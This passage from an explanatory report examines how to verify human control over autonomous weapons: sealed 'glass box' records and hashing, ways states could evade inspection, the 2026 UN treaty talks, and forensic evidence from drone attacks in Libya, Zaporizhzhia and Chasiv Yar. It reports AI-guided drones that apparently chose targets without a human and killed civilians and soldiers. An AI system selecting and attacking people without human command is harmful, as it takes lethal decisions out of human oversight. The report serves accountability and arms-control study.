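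In the strictest tests, the researchers blocked every route around their outside log, but a state would have a glass box in its own hangar for months between inspections. The result of 28 out of 28 is therefore not an estimate of how often a glass box would succeed.

### Unrecorded attacks and unregistered weapons

Altmann proposes that the organisation investigate attacks chosen at random or questioned by another party. Suppose a state records 10,000 attacks in a year, and in 100 of them software made the decision while the console recorded a false command. If the inspectors check 300 attacks at random, they have about a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one of the 100. With only 20 such attacks, the chance falls to about 45 per cent. The inspectors would still have to recognise the false command, and they cannot select an attack that was never recorded.

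To detect unrecorded attacks, Altmann relies on suspicious behaviour. A force may react faster than people could, or a swarm may split into more independent groups than the available operators could control. If 60 groups attack separately and the state has registered only 20 consoles, it would have to explain the mismatch. These signs would justify an investigation, but they are weak proof because one operator may legitimately direct several groups. A slow attack by a single drone would show neither sign.

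A weapon that the state never registered has no glass box. An unregistered drone works as well as a registered one, unlike a Starlink terminal, which cannot connect if it is unlisted. Altmann proposes that states exchange information about their weapon types and allow inspectors into bases and observers at military exercises. The organisation could also collect witness statements and search the internet.

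These measures have precedents in treaties on tanks and other heavy weapons. They would work less well for drones small enough to fit in a van, because a state can hide thousands of them in ordinary buildings. Registration still helps inspectors in one way, because any armed drone they find without a glass box is evidence of a violation, and they do not have to establish how anyone used it.

### A person who only presses the button

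A complete and unaltered record can show that a person pressed the button, but that person may have approved whatever the software suggested, as Patriot crews tended to do. Gubrud and Altmann require much more of the commander, who must have enough information to tell combatants from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment or target recognition, or else hold fire. The operator may have to take one unmistakable action to select the target and another to attack it.

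The sealed record would help investigators apply this standard because it includes what was on the screen. If the video clearly shows a school bus, a "tank" label beside it is a poor excuse for approving the attack. Timing can also help, since an operator who approved 200 targets at two seconds each was almost certainly not examining them. The eight seconds in the example are harder to judge because the operator may have been watching the truck for an hour, and the sealed record covers only a short period around the commands. A longer record would show this, but it would need more storage and contain more secrets.

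No record can show what the operator understood. Zhao makes the same point about office software, where a logged confirmation shows only that somebody using an account clicked a button. A treaty could set limits that inspectors can check, such as a minimum viewing time or a maximum number of targets per operator. These limits would prevent the worst cases of automatic approval, but an operator could still look at the screen for the required time without thinking.

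### Secrecy

Gubrud and Altmann expect states to accept inspections only if the inspectors learn very little. Hashes meet this condition well, and Altmann says that even someone who broke into the organisation's database would gain no useful intelligence. That is true of the hashes but less true of the times stored with them. A list of times for each console would reveal how often a unit attacks and when its crews rest. Collecting the entries later reduces this risk but gives the state longer to tamper with them.

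The release of records needs more design work. Gubrud and Altmann want a state to reveal only selected details, but if one hash covers the whole record, inspectors need the whole record to recompute it. The console could instead hash each part separately and then hash the results together:

h = H(h_video, h_commands, h_keys, h_sensors)

The state could then hand over the commands and the key codes, along with hashes of the video and the sensor data. Inspectors could recompute h without seeing the video or the sensor data themselves. Bindschaedler and colleagues' system uses a tree of hashes in a similar way. But a state with something to hide would withhold the video, the best evidence of what the operator saw, so the treaty would have to specify which parts a state must release.

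Altmann would also delay the release until the information no longer matters to the fighting, perhaps for months but probably not much more than a year. In a war that lasts several years, a year-old video may still reveal tactics the enemy would like to know. A state could also claim to have lost the record. The hash would prove that the record once existed, so the loss would look suspicious, but the inspectors would still not know what happened.

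Altmann argues that the main obstacle is a lack of political will. Armed forces already record their remote attacks, the hashing software is widely used, and he expects the extra cost to be negligible. He is probably right about large aircraft, but a $50 box would add a tenth to the price of a $500 drone, which is harder to call negligible when an army buys hundreds of thousands of them.

He concludes that inspectors could check compliance with "an adequate degree of certainty", but acknowledges in the same article that ways of cheating, and countermeasures against them, still need systematic study. His conclusion is premature until someone does that study. The scheme would make it much harder to alter a record after the fact, but nobody knows how often it would detect a state that planned its deception in advance.

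### The treaty talks of 2026

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts agreed on a set of elements for a possible instrument. In the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, says these cover the definition of the weapons, the existing law of war, human judgment and control, risk reduction, and accountability. In his summary, he does not mention inspections, sealed records or other means of verification.

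Several governments are also far from accepting the premise that a person must command each attack. Russia told the same meeting that states should decide for themselves what form human control takes. Türkiye said the agreed text should not be read as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use, according to a United Nations transcript.

The review conference met in Geneva from 16 November and ended early on 21 November. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that the conference gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The United States and Russia opposed binding rules. At the start of the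 conference, WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) reported that Washington had proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines.

Press accounts of the outcome do not mention any verification measure being adopted or discussed, though delegates may have raised the subject in meetings that journalists did not cover. Procedural disputes even kept the conference from reviewing how countries implement the existing convention. Verification has also received little attention in the wider debate. In 2024, Altmann called its absence striking, given its prominence in earlier arms control. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for separate UN discussions in June, called for traceability, auditing and reviews after military action, but it excludes autonomous weapons.

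The conference's president, Julien Thöni, said that the next two years should clarify which weapons countries can prohibit and which they can only regulate. If a treaty permits some autonomous attacks, a record of a person's command for each target will no longer be the right test. The console's box could instead seal the commander's limits on area, time and type of target before launch, and the weapon's box could record where and when the weapon fired. Inspectors would then check whether the attack stayed within the limits. A box could measure place and time fairly easily, but confirming the type of target would be much harder.

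### Building a glass box

In April 2024 Altmann wrote that the glass boxes, the algorithms and the communication with inspectors still had to be developed and tested. He suggested starting with simulations and moving to hardware, which would require help from governments. At that point, eleven years after the original proposal, there was no public sign of a working glass box, and it is unclear whether anyone has built one since.

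States could run a trial before any treaty exists. Altmann suggests that they could voluntarily deposit hashes with an intermediary they trust, which could later confirm that a recording was authentic. This could appeal to a government that expects false accusations, because it could answer them with evidence that it could not have edited after depositing the hash. It would do less to restrain a government that planned to break the rules, since that government could decline to take part.

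Before anyone relied on the glass boxes, independent testers could try to defeat them. DARPA gave its red team control of the Little Bird's camera software in 2017. A similar team could take over all of a drone's software and try to fire an inert missile without the box recording it.

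## Drone wreckage as evidence: Libya in 2020 and Zaporizhzhia in 2026

Without sealed records like those Gubrud and Altmann propose, or the access that the Patriot and Gettysburg investigators had, outsiders have to judge an attack from wreckage, witnesses and whatever the two sides choose to publish. Such evidence is often enough to identify a drone's model, but determining whether a person or the drone's software chose the target is much harder, because the answer may depend on a setting that left no trace.

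### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In 2020 Turkey was helping the government in Tripoli fight the forces of the Libyan commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel of experts monitoring the arms embargo on Libya for the United Nations (2021) wrote that armed drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" and other loitering munitions had "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's convoys and retreating troops. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish loitering munition, a drone that can circle over an area before crashing into a target.

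*Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) summarises this as an allegation that a Kargu-2 hunted down retreating soldiers. The panel's wording is less specific, because the "or" leaves open which weapon attacked whom. In the next paragraph, the panel says that both armed drones and autonomous weapons harassed the retreating troops, but it does not mention the Kargu-2 or any particular attack. The passage gives no date, place or casualty count for a Kargu-2 strike.

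The panel also wrote that the autonomous weapons were "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition". This could describe a missile flying to a target that its operator has already selected. But the panel called it a "fire, forget and find" capability, and "find" suggests that the weapons could search for targets themselves. The panel did not describe any occasion on which a Kargu-2 used this capability in an attack.

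The panel based its account of the fighting on confidential military sources, reports from the UN mission in Libya, two published studies, its own analysis and comments on social media. It mentioned no flight log, recovered software or witness who knew the drone's settings. This is understandable, because the panel was investigating arms deliveries. It listed the Kargu-2 as a Turkish transfer, identified on 27 May 2020, and the transfer broke the embargo whether or not anyone switched on an autonomous mode.

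Kallenborn reports that Ismail Demir, the head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, denied that anyone had used the Kargu-2 in this way but acknowledged that Turkish systems could have the technology. Turkey had an obvious interest in denying it, and outsiders can't check the denial any better than the claim.

Even an intact Kargu-2 might not have shown whether it attacked autonomously. Kallenborn, like Gubrud and Altmann, notes that autonomy may be only a software setting. Investigators would need a stored record of the drone's mode, the log from the operator's console or an intercepted radio signal from the attack.

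### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. One drone killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, and two men aged 41 and 48. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) recounts an August report in The New York Times that an experimental AI system had guided this drone without a human pilot.

The drone was a Molniya, a cheap plywood aircraft that a pilot normally steers by radio. In the wreckage of Molniyas that struck the city, Ukrainian investigators found video cameras and an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars. They found no antenna for communicating with an operator. The fatal drone had flown in a group of about six, and Ukrainian officials said none of the drones transmitted radio signals.

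The investigators could read the data on the drone's computer because it was unencrypted. The data included images of the terrain, which the drone could compare with its camera view to stay on course. The investigators also examined the code and said it showed which kinds of target the drone had been trained to recognise and attack.

They concluded that an operator programs the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, where the software picks an object such as a propane tank. Serhii Beskrestnov, the defence ministry adviser who also worked on Ukraine's Starlink restrictions, had described AI-equipped Molniyas similarly the day after the attack. In NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026), he said they had no antennas, control channels or satellite navigation, and could find a target after reaching a designated point.

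#### Who examined the drones

Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators examined the wreckage. Officials also showed reporters from The New York Times two drones that had largely survived, and the reporters photographed the computer inside each. Nvidia identified the computers from the photographs as Jetson Orin modules, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. This is the only known check of the hardware by anyone outside Ukraine, and it could not establish where the drones came from or what software they had run.

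Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the think tank CSIS, told the newspaper that this was the first documented case of a fully autonomous Russian drone killing civilians. Her outside assessment is useful, but there is no sign that she examined the code. No independent laboratory appears to have published an examination of the drone.

Meduza notes that the wreckage of the fatal drone does not appear in the newspaper's article. The evidence about that drone therefore comes partly from others of the same type. This is a reasonable basis for conclusions about its hardware, but drones with identical parts can run different software.

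The place where the drone exploded doesn't help either. It failed to clear an apartment building near the petrol station, hit a wall and detonated near people sheltering below. If it had flown straight into a propane tank, outsiders would at least know that its behaviour matched the description of its code.

#### Who chose the target

According to the Ukrainian account, a person chose the petrol station and the software chose what to hit there. Whether this counts as autonomous targeting depends partly on what "target" means. The software did little more than aim if the target was the station, but if the target was a propane tank, the person chose only the area to search.

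The drone's code might show how specifically the person chose the target. If the drone would also have attacked a tank it passed three streets earlier, the station was only a place to start looking. The choice was much more specific if the code prevented an attack anywhere else. The published accounts don't establish which was the case. Either way, someone sent an armed drone to a petrol station in a city, and the software's role doesn't remove that person's responsibility for the attack.

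### What drone forensics looks for

Kallenborn's essay takes its approach to such cases from Kallenborn and Plichta's research in *Sherlock Drone*. Like Gubrud and Altmann, Kallenborn would look for evidence of autonomy after an attack rather than before one. Russia and Ukraine have each built more than a million drones and lose enormous numbers of them, which leaves plenty of wreckage to examine.

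A flight log would usually be the most useful find, because it might show when the drone reached its search area, which objects the software detected and when the drone began its attack. Altitude data, photographs and video can fill gaps in the log. Nobody has published a log from the Kargu-2 or the Molniya.

Examiners can also trace the drone's components and reverse-engineer its software to work out what it does. Kallenborn considers the lack of any way to receive commands strong evidence that a drone operated autonomously. He treats the presence of an AI chip as inconclusive, but its absence as strong evidence that the drone could not operate autonomously. Judging by the chip works well for drones that recognise objects in video, but it would fail for a weapon that homes in on radar signals, because such a weapon can find a target without an AI chip.

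Investigators can measure reaction speed, which Altmann also suggested as a sign of autonomy, without opening the drone. Suppose a pilot needs half a second to see a truck swerve, react and send a command. A drone that repeatedly follows the truck within a tenth of a second is almost certainly steering itself. But many drones in Ukraine lock onto a target after an operator selects it, and they would react just as quickly. A fast reaction is therefore better evidence that the drone steered itself than that it chose the target.

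Altmann's other sign is that there are more independent groups than the available operators could control. This does not help in Zaporizhzhia, where six pilots could easily have flown the six drones. Even hundreds of drones might be following routes that people programmed in advance. Kallenborn suggests watching how a large group responds to something unexpected, because drones on fixed routes would not change course.

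He would combine this with intercepted orders, military doctrine and public statements, which can make a claim more plausible but provide little evidence about a particular drone on a particular day.

### Grading the clues from Zaporizhzhia

How much a clue proves depends on what else could explain it. A pilot might have steered the drone by radio or through a fibre-optic cable. A person might have set the exact aim point before launch, or the software might have chosen it once the drone was near the station.

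| Clue | Pilot using radio | Pilot using a cable | Aim point fixed before launch | Software chose the aim point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No antenna or other radio hardware | Ruled out | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| No radio signals in flight | Very unlikely | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Jetson Orin computer | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Stored pictures of the terrain | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |
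| Code that lists types of target | Possible | Possible | Less likely | Expected |

The missing antenna is the strongest evidence against a pilot using radio, provided the examiners also looked for small radio chips on the circuit boards. It does not rule out control by cable. *Russia's AI drone can't be jammed or detected* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) reports Beskrestnov's warning that Russia is testing a fibre-optic Molniya, which a person could fly without radio. But that version would need a spool of fibre, and the published descriptions of the AI version mention only a camera and a computer, so a cable is unlikely here.

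Ukrainian air defences observed radio silence during the flight of the group that included the drone that killed three people. The photographed wreckage belonged to other drones. Because a drone without an antenna cannot transmit, the silence is one of the few links between the fatal drone and the ones that survived.

The Jetson Orin is weak evidence of anything except computing power. Ukrainian investigators have linked it to four families of Russian weapons, including a cruise missile. In 2025, United24 Media described the same computer in a Shahed drone, and a Ukrainian specialist thought an operator might be able to guide that drone remotely. *“Molniya” with AI* (2025), by the Ukrainian think tank StateWatch, found that "artificial intelligence" was an exaggerated label for the video tracker in an earlier Molniya.

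The terrain pictures show how the drone could navigate without satellites, but a drone that navigates this way can still be flying to a point that a person marked on a map.

Only the code helps much in distinguishing an aim point fixed before launch from one the software chose. The rule for updating a belief makes the difference clear:

odds after = odds before × P(clue, if software chose) / P(clue, if a person fixed the aim point)

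Suppose the two explanations seem equally likely at first. A drone would lack an antenna under both, so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay even. Suppose also, with invented figures, that such code is present in 90 per cent of drones that choose their own aim point and 10 per cent of those that don't. Finding it would then give a ratio of 9 and raise the probability that the software chose the aim point from 50 to 90 per cent.

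### Evidence from one side of a war

Outsiders have seen only reports of what Ukrainian investigators found in the code. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the investigators would have reported such code whatever the computer contained, either by mistake or to help their side. They would then report it in 92 per cent of cases where the software chose (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9) and 28 per cent of cases where a person did (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1). The ratio drops from 9 to about 3.3, and the probability that the software chose drops from 90 to 77 per cent.

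The risk of a false report is probably lower than 20 per cent, because Ukraine needs to understand these drones to stop them. Tom's Hardware reports that Zaporizhzhia's defenders have put up plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition, so they presumably believe what their investigators told them. Ukraine also has an interest in drawing attention to Western electronics in Russian weapons, but inventing the missing antenna and the radio silence would do little to serve it.

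The sheeting could provide new evidence of how the drones aim. If they start missing covered tanks but still hit uncovered ones, they are probably aiming by sight, since sheeting would not affect a drone flying to fixed coordinates. A person could still have marked the tank in a photograph before launch. Outsiders could record the results without access to a drone.

Later summaries tend to drop the qualifications. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) attributes the conclusion to experts in its text but states it as fact in the headline. OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, calls the strike "one of the first confirmed cases". The entry is based on press coverage of the same Ukrainian investigators' findings, so it is not independent confirmation.

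Based on the published evidence, the drone almost certainly had no pilot when it hit the wall. Its software was probably choosing the final target, but that claim depends on one warring party's reading of the code.

### Ten drones near Chasiv Yar

A month before the attack on the petrol station, the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy made a similar claim about his own side. He told New Scientist that ten quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers without human control near Chasiv Yar in 2024. He spoke at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*.

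The drones flew to the front, switched to what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode" and searched for targets on their own. He said there was no connection to them and no video, according to AVbrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. Piloted drones later inspected the area and found "a couple" of dead soldiers, according to AI Directory, and Kokhanovskyy's team concluded that the autonomous drones had killed them.

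This account is much weaker evidence than the wreckage from Zaporizhzhia. Chasiv Yar was a heavily contested part of the front, and artillery or a piloted drone might have killed the soldiers. Pictures of the same ground just before the test would have helped, as would fragments of the quadcopters beside the bodies. Without either, the account shows at most that someone launched the drones and that there were bodies in the area afterwards. It could still be true. Kokhanovskyy would know how his company had programmed its drones, but he could not know what they hit without video.

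Kokhanovskyy's account is good advertising for his drones, so it is less credible than an admission that embarrassed him would usually be. It is awkward for the Ukrainian government, which officially does not field weapons that select and attack targets without a person. *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that he is now building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones and that Kyiv has not confirmed the test. Kokhanovskyy says his company has not repeated it.

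Vague language makes such claims harder to interpret. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that Ukraine has no formal definition of an autonomous weapon and that its military uses "autonomous" and "unmanned" interchangeably. A brief official statement about "autonomous" drones might therefore refer to ordinary remotely piloted ones, though Kokhanovskyy described what his drones did in enough detail to avoid this ambiguity.

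The test also shows why the most autonomous attacks may leave the least evidence. A piloted drone sends video to an operator, who may save it, and the enemy can intercept its radio signals. Ten drones that cut their links leave no such video or signals, and any recordings they make onboard will probably be destroyed in the explosion.

### Encryption, self-destruction and custody

The investigators in Zaporizhzhia were lucky that they could read the computers. If the storage had been encrypted, they would still have had the camera, the Jetson Orin and the missing antenna, but not the terrain pictures or the code. They could have ruled out a pilot using radio, but they would not have learned who had chosen the aim point. Encrypting a small computer is easy, and Russia has a good reason to do it now that it knows what Ukraine has read.

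Some AI-equipped Molniyas also have a separate explosive circuit that fires when someone opens the top cover, according to Beskrestnov. This endangers the examiners and can destroy the memory they want to read. It also skews the sample toward drones whose explosives failed, because investigators learn most from those. These drones are typical of the rest if the failures are random, but if failures are more common in an early test batch, investigators may be studying software that Russia has already replaced.

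Military drones are harder to analyse than commercial ones, even when they survive. Examiners can often compare a recovered drone of a popular commercial model with a known copy of its software, but Kallenborn notes that no such reference exists for military drones. JAPCC's *Drone Forensics* says custom and heavily modified drones pose a similar challenge. A workshop that changes its drones' software every few weeks can therefore make old findings unreliable without intending to hide anything.

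The side that holds the ground collects the wreckage. Ukrainian forces recovered the drones in Zaporizhzhia, decided which ones to show and controlled access to the code. Any remains of Kokhanovskyy's quadcopters fell near Russian positions, so Russia was better placed to examine them. In both cases the side with the evidence was also the side under attack, so it had reason both to investigate carefully and to make its enemy look bad.

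Recovery teams could help address later doubts about the evidence by photographing the wreckage in place, copying the computer's memory and giving an outside body the hash of the copy as soon as they recover a drone. Ideally, an outside observer would be present from the start, in case someone altered the computer before its memory was copied. Sending an observer is dangerous near the front but feasible in a city like Zaporizhzhia.

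Ukraine could also let an independent laboratory choose several of the surviving drones and examine them. Conflict Armament Research, an organisation that traces weapons, already does this kind of work on components. If the laboratory found the same target-selection code in drones from different attacks, a mistake or a planted file would be a much less likely explanation. Ukraine may hesitate because publishing the details would help Russia correct its mistakes. The laboratory could keep the code secret and publish only whether it lets the drone choose a target and how far from the programmed point the drone may search.
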